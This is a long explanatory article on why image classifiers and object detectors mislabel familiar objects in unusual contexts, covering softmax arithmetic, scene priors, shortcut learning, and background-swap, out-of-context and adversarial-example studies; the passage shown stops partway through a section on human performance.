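# How image classifiers mislabel familiar objects in unusual settings (the "banana on a motorbike" problem)

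## What a classifier does with a banana on a motorbike

An image classifier is a computer model that scores each label in a fixed list for a given image and outputs the label with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs labelled by people. The best known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 labels. The strongest models now agree with its reference labels on about nine test photographs in ten, but they do worse on familiar objects in unusual settings. A model that recognises bananas in fruit bowls and motorbikes on roads may, with high confidence, mislabel a photograph of a banana on a motorbike's saddle.

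"Banana on a motorbike" is an informal name for this problem, not the title of a test set. People use it for several different events, and telling them apart takes some arithmetic.

### From pixels to percentages

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. It passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and the last layer produces one score per label. The multipliers, called weights, are random at the start of training, so the scores mean nothing. The training program then feeds in a photograph, compares the scores with the label that a person attached, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that favours that label. It repeats this over more than a million photographs, usually many times. Because nobody specifies what a banana looks like, anything in the pixels that helps to predict the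 label "banana" can come to raise its score.

Scores can be negative or very large, so they are hard to read on their own. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n labels, the probability of label i is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

where exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The results are all positive, they add up to 1, and they keep the order of the scores. Teaching notes from Calvin University compare the function to a rule that turns players' skill scores into their chances of winning. The comparison is a good one because the labels really do compete: one can gain only what the others lose.

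Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives the photograph of the banana on the saddle scores of 12 for "motorcycle", 9 for "banana" and 5 for "helmet". The exponentials of these scores are about 162,755, 8,103 and 148, and their sum is about 171,006. Dividing each by the sum gives 95% for "motorcycle", 5% for "banana" and under 0.1% for "helmet". The classifier's confidence is the probability of its top label, here 95%. The formula does not guarantee that answers given at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

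The gap between 12 and 9 makes "motorcycle" twenty times as probable as "banana". *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the ratio between two labels' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to all three scores would therefore leave the percentages unchanged. A longer list of labels would also change little. If 997 more labels each scored 0, they would take about 0.6% between them.

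The same chapter explains how training corrects the scores. The penalty for each photograph, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the photograph's label. If the banana photograph is labelled "motorcycle", the penalty is 0.05. If it is labelled "banana", the penalty is 3.05, and the correction pushes the banana score up and the motorcycle score down almost equally. Training then penalizes the model for naming a motorcycle that is plainly in the picture, because softmax classification assumes that each image belongs to exactly one class.

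The 5% for "banana" therefore estimates, at best, how often a person who had to choose one label for such a photograph would choose "banana", not the chance that a banana is present. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry garment that is a shirt with probability 60% and a T-shirt with probability 40%. A model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting exactly those probabilities. Two objects side by side produce the same kind of split even when the photograph is clear.

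### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose that the photograph contains no helmet. The table shows three sets of scores that the classifier might produce for it.

| Scores: motorcycle, banana, helmet | Probabilities | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 5 | 95%, 5%, under 0.1% | The model names the other object present |
| 12, 2, 5 | 99.9%, under 0.01%, under 0.1% | The model misses the banana |
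| 5, 9, 12 | under 0.1%, 5%, 95% | The model reports something that is not there |

The top label is "motorcycle" in both of the first two rows, so it doesn't show how they differ. The model is more confident in the second row because it assigns less probability to the banana, which now ranks below a helmet that isn't in the image. The model's answer in the third row is plainly wrong, whatever one thinks of giving each image a single label.

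Real systems also make that last kind of mistake. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Shane, 2018) describes how Microsoft's image-tagging service reported sheep in green, treeless landscapes that contained none. The service had presumably learned from many photographs of sheep in such landscapes.

People who check a model's answers by hand can tell whether the model or the reference label is wrong if they check each separately. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) instructs human judges to check first whether the image contains the object named by the reference label, and then whether it contains an object that a model named. If both are there, the judges mark both as correct. The model alone is wrong only when the reference object is present and the model's object is absent. The instructions also cover images where the reference label is wrong, which is common.

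### When "motorcycle" is no error

A single-label test marks an answer as right if it matches the one label recorded for the photograph. When a photograph shows two objects, the choice of label may be arbitrary. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers usually use to compare models. They found that 33.3% of the photographs had several valid labels. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing on ImageNet's list. The original label typically came from the search query used to find the photograph, and often it did not name the most prominent object. If someone had found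 the banana picture by searching for "banana", then "motorcycle" would count as an error.

The share of photographs with several labels depends on how thoroughly the annotators look. Earlier relabelling efforts put it between 11% and about 22%. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, but things a few dozen pixels wide could be recognised only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so they narrowed the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Even at the lowest estimate, a classifier can be marked wrong for a sensible answer on thousands of photographs.

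Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 ImageNet classifiers on the original validation set and on ImageNetV2, a later test set built to copy it. When only one label per image counted as correct, every model scored lower on ImageNetV2, by roughly 6 to 14 percentage points. When any valid label counted, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was under one point. The gap shrank because far more photographs in ImageNetV2 had several valid labels, about 48% compared with 16% in the original set. Some of the models' apparent fragility therefore came from the single-label scoring, though for many models a gap remained.

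Scores on the relabelled validation set improve less for models trained directly on ImageNet's labels. The strongest one that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, gained only 0.05 percentage points, whereas general-purpose models that answer in words gained 5 to 6. These are net figures, because a model can gain points for naming a valid second object and lose as many where it used to agree with a wrong label.

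Anzaku and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on single labels can still detect the second object. They took as many of its top answers as the image had valid labels (two for a banana on a motorbike) and calculated the share that were correct. By this rule, the first row of the table scores 100% and the second 50%. To rule out help from the surroundings, they cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed two to nine of them at random on a black canvas. The networks could still rank several of the objects near the top, though models differed widely. Accuracy was lower than on real photographs, possibly because the objects no longer appeared in their usual combinations. The test makes the task easier by supplying the number of objects.

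Scoring each label separately removes the forced choice. A multi-label classifier applies a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), to each score instead of one softmax over the whole list, so "motorcycle" and "banana" can both come out near 100%. *The ISTI Rapid Response on Exploring Cloud Computing 2018* (2019) compared the two designs on drawings of bicycles. Google's Inception model returned a ranked list with confidences that had to sum to 1, while Amazon's Rekognition service gave each label it returned a separate score. Any fixed list can also lack a needed label. Inception had none for a plain bicycle, only ones such as "mountain bike" and "unicycle", so the testers had to accept any of these as correct.

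A system that judges each label separately needs its own training, because softmax training determines only the differences between scores. Applying a sigmoid to the softmax-trained scores of 12, 9 and 5 would give every label a probability above 99%, even the absent helmet. Subtracting 10 from each score would not change the softmax result, but the sigmoid would then give 88%, 27% and 0.7%.

Separate scoring no longer treats naming the other object as an error, and it also lets a tester count misses and false reports separately. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel trained classifiers to answer 171 yes-or-no questions of the form "is there a surfboard in this image?". They call an image a "hard positive" if the object is present in an unusual context, and a "hard negative" if the context is usual but the object is absent. A classifier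 that gets a hard positive wrong has missed an object that is there, such as a banana on a motorbike, while one that gets a hard negative wrong has reported an object that isn't, such as a sheep on an empty hillside. On nearly all the questions, the average penalty was higher for both kinds of image than for ordinary ones.

### Out of distribution and out of context

Researchers often use two terms for unusual images and do not always distinguish them. Both terms refer to the training distribution, which is the population of images that the training data came from, with its typical combinations of object, scene and viewpoint.

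An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that is absent or very rare in that population. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish two ways this can happen in *ImageNet-OOD*. In semantic shift, the image shows a class that the model has no label for. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fish. In covariate shift, the classes are familiar but the images look different, as when a model trained on photographs receives sketches. Some researchers instead count an image as out-of-distribution whenever the model gets it wrong. That definition may suit an engineer who wants to detect failures, but it can't help explain them.

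An out-of-context image shows a known object in surroundings where it rarely or never appears in the training data. Context means everything in the image except the object to be named, including any other objects. Madras and Zemel place such images in regions of the training distribution where examples are rare but still possible.

Neither property implies the other. A pencil sketch of bananas in a fruit bowl is out of distribution for a model trained on photographs, even though the bananas are in a usual place. Conversely, suppose a training set has 20,000 photographs of surfboards, 600 of them taken in a garage. A surfboard in a garage is out of context, since only 3% of the boards are in one, but 600 photographs are many examples to learn from, so a new picture of this kind is not out of distribution. The banana on the motorbike is probably both out of context and out of distribution for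 a model trained on ImageNet alone. For a model trained on billions of images from the web, it may be only out of context, but someone would have to count similar images in the training data to be certain.

Whether an image counts as out of context also depends on which part of the context one measures. Madras and Zemel tried two rules. The first flags an image if it lacks the large things that usually appear with the object, such as road with cars or grass with cows. The second flags an image if its caption is far from the average caption for that object. A photograph taken inside an aeroplane is out of context for "airplane" by the first rule, because no sky is visible. An aeroplane against the sky can be out of context by the second rule if the rest of the scene is unusual enough.

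### Three kinds of adversarial example

Out-of-context images also get mixed up with adversarial examples, a name that covers three different things.

A small-perturbation adversarial example is an image altered to make a model err, with changes too slight for people to notice. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and uses an optimisation procedure to search for the pattern of tiny pixel changes that most increases the model's error. In the standard illustration, the attacker adds a faint layer of what looks like noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". Context cannot explain the error, because the scene has not changed.

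Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that people label easily but models reliably get wrong. Gizmodo reported one in which a classifier labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no carved pumpkin. In another, a model labelled a dragonfly as a banana, and the researchers guessed that a nearby yellow shovel was the reason. The researchers found these pictures, which nobody had designed to deceive, by searching for photographs on which models fail.

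The widest of the three terms, "unrestricted adversarial example", covers any image, however made, that people label without doubt and that an attacker has chosen because a model mislabels it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which models would answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Models had to get at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right, which prevented them from abstaining on everything. An attacker would win with a single image that every human judge called a bird and the model called a bicycle, or the reverse. Attackers could rotate pictures, alter pixels or find photographs by trial and error. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes an earlier example, a psychedelically coloured picture of a toaster that misled a network when placed beside a banana. According to eCampusOntario's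 *Adversarial Example in Physical World*, the picture was a printed sticker designed in 2017, and it made a classifier trained on ImageNet label the banana as a toaster.

Whether a photograph of a banana on a motorbike is an adversarial example, and of what kind, depends on how classifiers label it. If the label is "motorcycle", no human judge would call it false, so the photograph is not an adversarial example. If many models label it "helmet", it is a natural adversarial example, and if an attacker staged the scene to get that label, it is also an unrestricted one. To avoid ambiguous cases, Brown and colleagues admitted only pictures on which all the judges agreed, a rule that would probably exclude a bird perched on a bicycle.

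## How the background becomes evidence for the label

Certain objects and scenes tend to appear together in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, keyboards lie in front of monitors, and bananas appear in kitchens and shops far more often than on motorbikes. A classifier that can distinguish a kitchen from a road therefore has information about the label even without the banana's pixels. Because this information improves accuracy on ordinary photographs, the classifier learns to use it during training. In a photograph of a banana on a motorbike saddle, the same information is evidence against the correct label.

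### Why training rewards the surroundings

The label "cow" records that a photograph contains a cow but not where, so the training program treats every pixel alike when it adjusts the weights to make that label more probable. If green appears along the bottom of most cow photographs, and treating it as evidence for "cow" does little harm on the rest, the weights that link green to "cow" grow.

Here, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object, such as grass for cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. Its example is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right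 or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions.

At least three rules fit those training images equally well. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third uses the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. No training image contradicts any of these rules, so the network could not learn from the images that shape was the intended one. A test set drawn from the same source would not have revealed the problem either.

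The rule a network learns depends partly on which rule is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual training procedure favours simple functions, and that cross-entropy does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works. For each training image, cross-entropy pushes up the correct label's score with a strength equal to one minus the probability the network already gives that label. If grass alone raises the probability of "cow" to 95%, the push is 0.05, a twentieth of its maximum, which is too weak to teach the network much about horns and hooves. Cows on beaches still produce a strong push, but the training data contains few of them.

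*DECAF* (You, 2026) tests which cue networks use to classify computer-generated objects in a room. During training, the colour of the wall was correlated with the shape of the object, which was the label, so a network could learn to use either cue. *DECAF* then reverses the link between wall colour and label. Networks that relied on the wall lost accuracy, while those that used shape remained stable. A network could also switch from one cue to the other during training.

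### Object evidence times scene evidence

A short formula describes how the two kinds of evidence ought to combine:

P(label | image) ∝ P(object features | label) × P(label | scene)

The first factor is how probable the object's pixels are if the label is right. The second is how often the label is right in scenes of this kind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each label's probability is its product divided by the sum of the products for all labels.

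The formula simplifies one that Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, derived from Bayes' rule. They split the image into local features L, which belong to the object, and context features C, which belong to everything around it. For an object O this gives

P(O | L, C) = P(L | O, C) × P(O | C) / P(L | C)

The denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels when comparing labels. The short version also replaces P(L | O, C) with P(L | O). This independence assumption means that once we know the object is a banana, the scene gives no further information about what its pixels look like. The assumption holds only roughly. A banana on a motorbike may lie in hard sunlight or under a strap, and Torralba and Sinha themselves mention lighting and pose as ways that surroundings change an object's appearance.

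An example with invented numbers shows what the formula can do. Suppose the pixels of the yellow object on the saddle are 100 times as probable for a banana as for a helmet. Suppose also that in motorbike scenes the label "banana" has a probability of 0.0001 and "helmet" one of 0.05. The odds of banana against helmet are then

100 × (0.0001 / 0.05) = 100 × 0.002 = 0.2

Helmet is five times as probable as banana, so it has 83% of their combined probability. This calculation compares only the two labels for the yellow object, and "motorcycle" may well be more probable than either. The object's own pixels were clearly stronger evidence for banana, but the evidence from the scene outweighed them.

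If the same object is in a kitchen, "banana" might have a probability of 0.02 and "helmet" one of 0.0005. The scene then favours banana by 40 to 1, and the combined odds are 4,000 to 1, though the pixels alone would have been enough. The scene matters more if a tea towel covers half the banana and the visible part looks more like a helmet, by 5 to 1. The pixels alone would then make helmet the more likely label, at 83%. With the kitchen included, the odds for banana are 0.2 × 40 = 8 to 1, which makes banana more likely, at 89%.

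A neural network can easily combine the two factors, even though it has no separate parts for them, because softmax turns an addition to a label's score into a multiplication of its odds. In the motorbike example, the object adds 4.6 to the banana's lead over the helmet and the scene subtracts 6.2, leaving the helmet 1.6 ahead.

If these numbers are the true frequencies, "helmet" is the best guess, because five out of six such objects in motorbike scenes are helmets. "Banana" becomes the better guess only when the pixels favour it by more than 500 to 1. A sharp photograph of a whole banana should easily exceed that. If its pixels favoured banana by a million to one, the odds would be 2,000 to 1 for banana despite the motorbike. A classifier that still answers "helmet" has probably extracted too little information from the object or given the scene too much weight. It may, for instance, count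 the wheel, the handlebars and the road as three independent reasons to expect a helmet, although they nearly always appear together. It may also underestimate the probability of a banana appearing with a motorbike because the training set contains no example of it, so the loss never penalizes an estimate that is far too low.

### Sheep in kitchens

Microsoft's tagging service reported sheep in empty green landscapes, as one would expect if the scene factor outweighed weak evidence about the object. Shane also collected examples of the reverse case, real sheep in places where sheep are rarely found. Image-labelling programs labelled sheep indoors as cats, and sheep on leashes as dogs. They also labelled sheep or goats in someone's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or, possibly, giraffes.

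The formula explains most of these examples. Woolly texture fits a sheep, a dog and a cat fairly well, so the object's pixels are consistent with several labels, and the scene determines which one the classifier chooses. Shane gives much the same explanation, that fur together with kitchen shapes suggests a cat. The sheep painted orange, which were labeled as flowers, are different because the object itself had changed. The examples come from a Twitter thread of funny mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

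### Experiments that take object and background apart

One can measure how much a background reveals about the label by removing the object and testing whether a network can still name it. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, used ImageNet photographs on which people had drawn a box around the object, and blacked out the contents of the box. They excluded training photographs in which the object filled more than half the frame, and trained AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, on the remaining 289,031. It correctly named the missing object, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 14.4% of the test photographs, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. The correct label was among its top five in 29.6%.

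Zhu and colleagues also compared the network with people, after merging the 1,000 labels into 127 broader ones that volunteers could remember. On backgrounds alone, the network scored 41.7% and the volunteers 18.4%. On cropped objects, the volunteers did better, scoring 81.3% to the network's 75.3%. The background test somewhat favored the network, which had trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out photographs, while the volunteers presumably hadn't practiced. Still, the backgrounds clearly contained information that people did not extract.

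A network can learn from backgrounds, but this does not prove that an ordinary classifier uses them. When Zhu and colleagues gave the blacked-out photographs to an AlexNet trained on whole ones, it scored only 3.8%. However, a large black rectangle is itself unusual input for such a network. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig filled the hole with plausible scenery instead, and recent classifiers averaged 13.3%.

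Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a test that keeps the object in view. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training and 450 test photographs each, and called the result ImageNet-9. Like Zhu and colleagues, they first trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified about 40–50% of test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the hole where the object had been. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the bare backgrounds, apparently by inferring the object's size from the hole.

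For the main test, they cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from either another photograph of the same class or a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Both versions contain the same object and rough edges, so any difference in accuracy must come from the background's class. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all of ImageNet, scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points across five ImageNet-trained models and about 13 to 22 for models trained only on the nine classes.

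Most objects therefore kept their label on a random background. But for 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find some background that made the model answer with the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds made the model label up to 52% of the non-insect objects "insect". Because these figures come from a deliberate search for harmful backgrounds, the gap of 6 to 22 points is the better guide to everyday harm.

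Xiao and colleagues also report that models needed the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs. They counted a photograph if the model classified the original correctly but failed after they pasted the object onto a random background. The true share is probably lower, because this count includes errors caused by the cutting and pasting itself. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes dropped from 96.3% accuracy on the originals to 89.9% on composites with backgrounds from the same class.

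Their most direct evidence on why networks use backgrounds comes from retraining a network on composites with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. This network scored about 15% on backgrounds alone, barely above chance. On test composites with random backgrounds, it beat a conventionally trained network with the same loss function by 17.3 points, though it did worse on untouched photographs. Enlarging the training set without changing how objects and backgrounds were paired raised accuracy on every test but barely narrowed the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds.

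Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at labelling backgrounds shown without the object, but they were also less affected by misleading backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) applies the ImageNet-9 test to image encoders trained on captioned pictures from the web, and even the most robust of them still loses some accuracy when the backgrounds change.

Context also includes the other objects in a photograph. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured their influence by erasing one object at a time from everyday photographs and filling the hole. Their classifier scored each of 80 kinds of object separately. A photograph of a desk with its keyboard erased should get a lower "keyboard" score than any version that keeps the keyboard but loses another object. The scores violated this order in 34% of cases, averaged over all kinds of object. The classifier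 often failed to recognise a keyboard once the monitor was erased.

For some labels, the background is nearly enough for a classifier to predict the label. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet classes for which several networks respond to the background largely regardless of whether the object is there. For "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, the networks seem to respond to the military uniform below the hat.

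As a classifier processes an image, information from a background cue spreads to other positions, including those of the object. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of images, one with a background cue and one without. They replaced the network's internal values at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect on the label in early layers but little of it in later layers, because the information had already spread.

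### Camera traps and cows on beaches

Results from composite images may not hold for real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras in the wild that take a picture when an animal sets them off. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covered 15 animal classes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine new locations.

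The classifier mislabeled 19% of the images from known locations and 41% from new ones. The mix of species was similar at both, so unfamiliar animals do not explain the rise. The classifier needed about 20 times as many training examples per class (10,000 instead of 500) to reach the same error rate at new locations as at known ones.

The background accounts for only part of this. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rate was 8% at known locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11. New locations also differ in lighting, camera type and the distance and angle at which animals pass, and even a tight crop keeps some of the ground. Training on all the available images from the same ten places, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

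The same paper is a source of the field's best-known example, a classifier that fails to recognize a cow without grass. It shows three photographs with the tags that Clarifai, a commercial service, gave them. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top tags were "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each at 99%. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 97% or more. A third picture, also with cattle by the water, got "mammal" at 96% but no "cow" among the top five. The tags for the beach scene all appear to be true, so the error was leaving out the cow. Three pictures can illustrate this weakness but are too few to measure it, and the main evidence for the argument is the camera-trap data.

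### Whether using context is an error

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers should use the background. Many consider it a shortcut that training should remove. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) formalises this view by treating the object as the cause of the label and the background as merely correlated with it in the training data. On this account, a classifier that uses the background will fail when that correlation no longer holds. Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut that hardly anyone would defend. A network that detected pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

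Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that not all such links should be called "spurious correlations". Some surroundings are real evidence of what an object is. Many fungi, for example, grow only in certain habitats, and when the researchers trained a classifier on images cropped to the mushroom, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.0%. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who trained separate classifiers on the objects and the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. The background classifier was right on nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

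Their own tests show what a classifier gains and loses without context. They used a detector to find likely objects and had classifiers label only the crop. SigLIP2, a vision-language model that matches images to captions, dropped from 82.1% to 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural adversarial examples, it rose from 60.9% to 64.6%. ConvNeXt, a smaller network trained on ImageNet alone, lost almost nothing on ordinary photographs and went from 10.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-A. Removing the background thus helped where the surroundings mislead, and for SigLIP2 it hurt where they inform. (A method that chooses between the crop and the whole image kept much of the benefit of each.)

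These figures mix several effects. The detector sometimes crops the wrong object, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to context. Cropping also enlarges the object. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints, cropping to the object raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%, but cropping every picture to its center raised it to 37.5%. The center crop also removes some background, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from removing context and how much from enlarging the object.

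People also use context, and the way they use it suggests that the scene should decide the label only when the object itself is unclear. Torralba and Sinha describe a blurred street scene in which observers see one dark shape as a car and another as a pedestrian, although the second is the same shape turned by 90 degrees. In a sharp version, they easily recognise the turned car. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but missing context impairs their answers much less than it impairs those of networks. The formula roughly meets this standard when the object evidence is good.

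By that standard, a classifier that uses the kitchen to identify a half-hidden banana is doing nothing wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the mushroom example shows that it can differ from task to task. But Xiao and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs contain a recognisable object, and their models still relabelled many objects when only the background changed. Janouskova and colleagues imagine a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. The snow is a fair reason to consider "snow leopard", but not to keep that label when the cheetah's coat is in plain view.

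## What happens when object and scene disagree

When an object's surroundings suggest a different label from the object itself, a model may miss the object, mislabel it, or change its output for something else in the picture. All three happened in a 2018 experiment that used an image of an elephant.

### An elephant in the living room

Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and give the box a label and a confidence score, so they can report many objects or none. To test them, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a picture of a living room, at a different place each time. Both pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. The detectors had also trained on COCO.

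At many positions, the detector did not report an elephant. At one, it labeled the elephant "chair", and according to Quanta Magazine it sometimes used the label "sheep". The elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch. The detector no longer reported a cup and some books, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

To measure how common such effects are, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 pictures and moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. They compared the boxes around the original objects before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the old and new boxes overlapped by less than half on average. About 21% of positions were affected. In most of these, the pasted object hid part of something else. Where it covered none of the detected objects, the share was 4.5%, so effects at a distance occur, but much less often than the living room example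 suggests.

These errors may have causes other than an unfamiliar combination of objects. Similar errors appeared when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph. In one such picture, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs lack, which may contribute to the errors.

Distant pixels can change a label because each layer of the network combines neighboring values from the layer before. In many networks, each value depends on a small window of these, say 3 × 3. A value in the first layer then depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5 and one in the tenth on 21 × 21. This region of pixels is called the receptive field, and it grows much faster in most detectors because they also shrink the grid several times. When the detector labels a box, the values inside the box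 therefore carry information from well outside it. The box is also a rectangle, so it contains some background even when it fits the object tightly.

A test on a single picture shows both effects. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra". When they also blacked out the background inside the box, it changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog", although the cat's pixels had not changed.

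A detector's last step can also spread an error. Detectors usually produce many overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest confidence and delete those that overlap it. If an elephant hides part of a chair and the detector no longer produces the "chair" box, a "couch" box that would have been deleted can survive. That box may in turn delete another, and so on across the room. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation but do not test it.

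Newer detectors mostly fail by leaving the object out. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) moved objects from COCO photographs onto new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false reports fell by 33% to 61%. The drop in false reports is partly expected, because the researchers chose backgrounds without detectable objects. The boxes that the detectors discarded are more informative. On the backgrounds where the object is least likely to appear, the share of objects with any matching box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5%. Where a box remained, its confidence fell by only about 3%.

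A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot leave the object unlabeled. If the score for "banana" drops far enough, another label ranks first.

### Real photographs of familiar things in odd places

Search engines can find real photographs of unusual combinations, which avoids the problems of pasting objects into scenes. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) searched the web for phrases such as "bird indoors" and collected about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Paid workers then recorded the object, time of day, weather and location in each photograph. *FOCUS* treats night, rain, snow and fog as uncommon, along with locations that are rare for the object, such as grass for a ship.

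All eight models tested did worse as the number of uncommon features in a photograph rose. Accuracy was 21.6 to 29.8 percentage points lower on photographs with at least one uncommon feature than on those with none. It fell by 17 to 23 points in unusual weather and 15 to 20 in unusual locations, but only 0 to 12 at night. The figure for night may be too low, because most of the bad-weather photographs were taken by day, which lowers the daytime average.

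These gaps are larger than the 6 to 14 points that Xiao and colleagues measured by swapping backgrounds, but context is not their only cause. Fog and snow hide parts of the object. Aeroplanes on water are often seaplanes, and ImageNet's aeroplane labels are "airliner" and "warplane", so the object itself is unfamiliar too. Some answers may also be defensible. A ResNet-50 labelled one picture taken at sea "seashore", which counts as an error because it names none of the ten objects. It also labelled a cat standing in water "brown bear", which is clearly wrong.

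The banana on the motorbike differs from most of these photographs in that the misleading context is another object. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, studied this case with a measure of how often two kinds of object appear together, called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If p(a) and p(b) are the shares of photographs that contain objects a and b, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both, then

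NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 if two objects appear together as often as expected by chance, and it ranges from −1 for pairs that never appear together to 1 for pairs that always do. Suppose that 3% of photographs contain a motorbike and 2% contain a banana. By chance, 0.06% would contain both. If only 0.006% do, the NPMI is log(0.1) / −log(0.00006), or about −0.24.

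Gairola and colleagues calculated this for every pair of COCO's 80 object types. They then compared how well models recognised an object beside the objects most typically found with it, such as a toaster with a microwave, and beside those least typically found with it, such as a toaster with a car. On unedited photographs, models scored between 5.4 and 11.0 points lower on the atypical pairings. The scores can't be compared between models because they combine misses and false reports differently for different models.

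The researchers used an image generator to create realistic scenes with pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO, such as a toaster and a giraffe. Classification got worse as the number of mismatched objects increased. A classifier built on DINOv3, a network first trained on unlabelled images, scored 92.0 on objects shown without companions in unusual surroundings and 48.0 on objects with four mismatched companions. It scored 88.6 with four typical companions, so clutter alone does not explain the drop.

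### How far people have the same trouble

People can also have trouble with such pictures, at least when they see them briefly. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a 3D simulator of furnished apartments to make 15,773 test images with 36 kinds of household object. Some images broke a single rule of ordinary scenes by floating the object 25 centimetres above its support, putting it somewhere unlikely (a microwave in a bathroom, for example), or enlarging it to two to four times its normal size. Others combined floating with an unlikely place. For comparison, the set also included ordinary scenes and scenes with everything but the object replaced by grey or noise.

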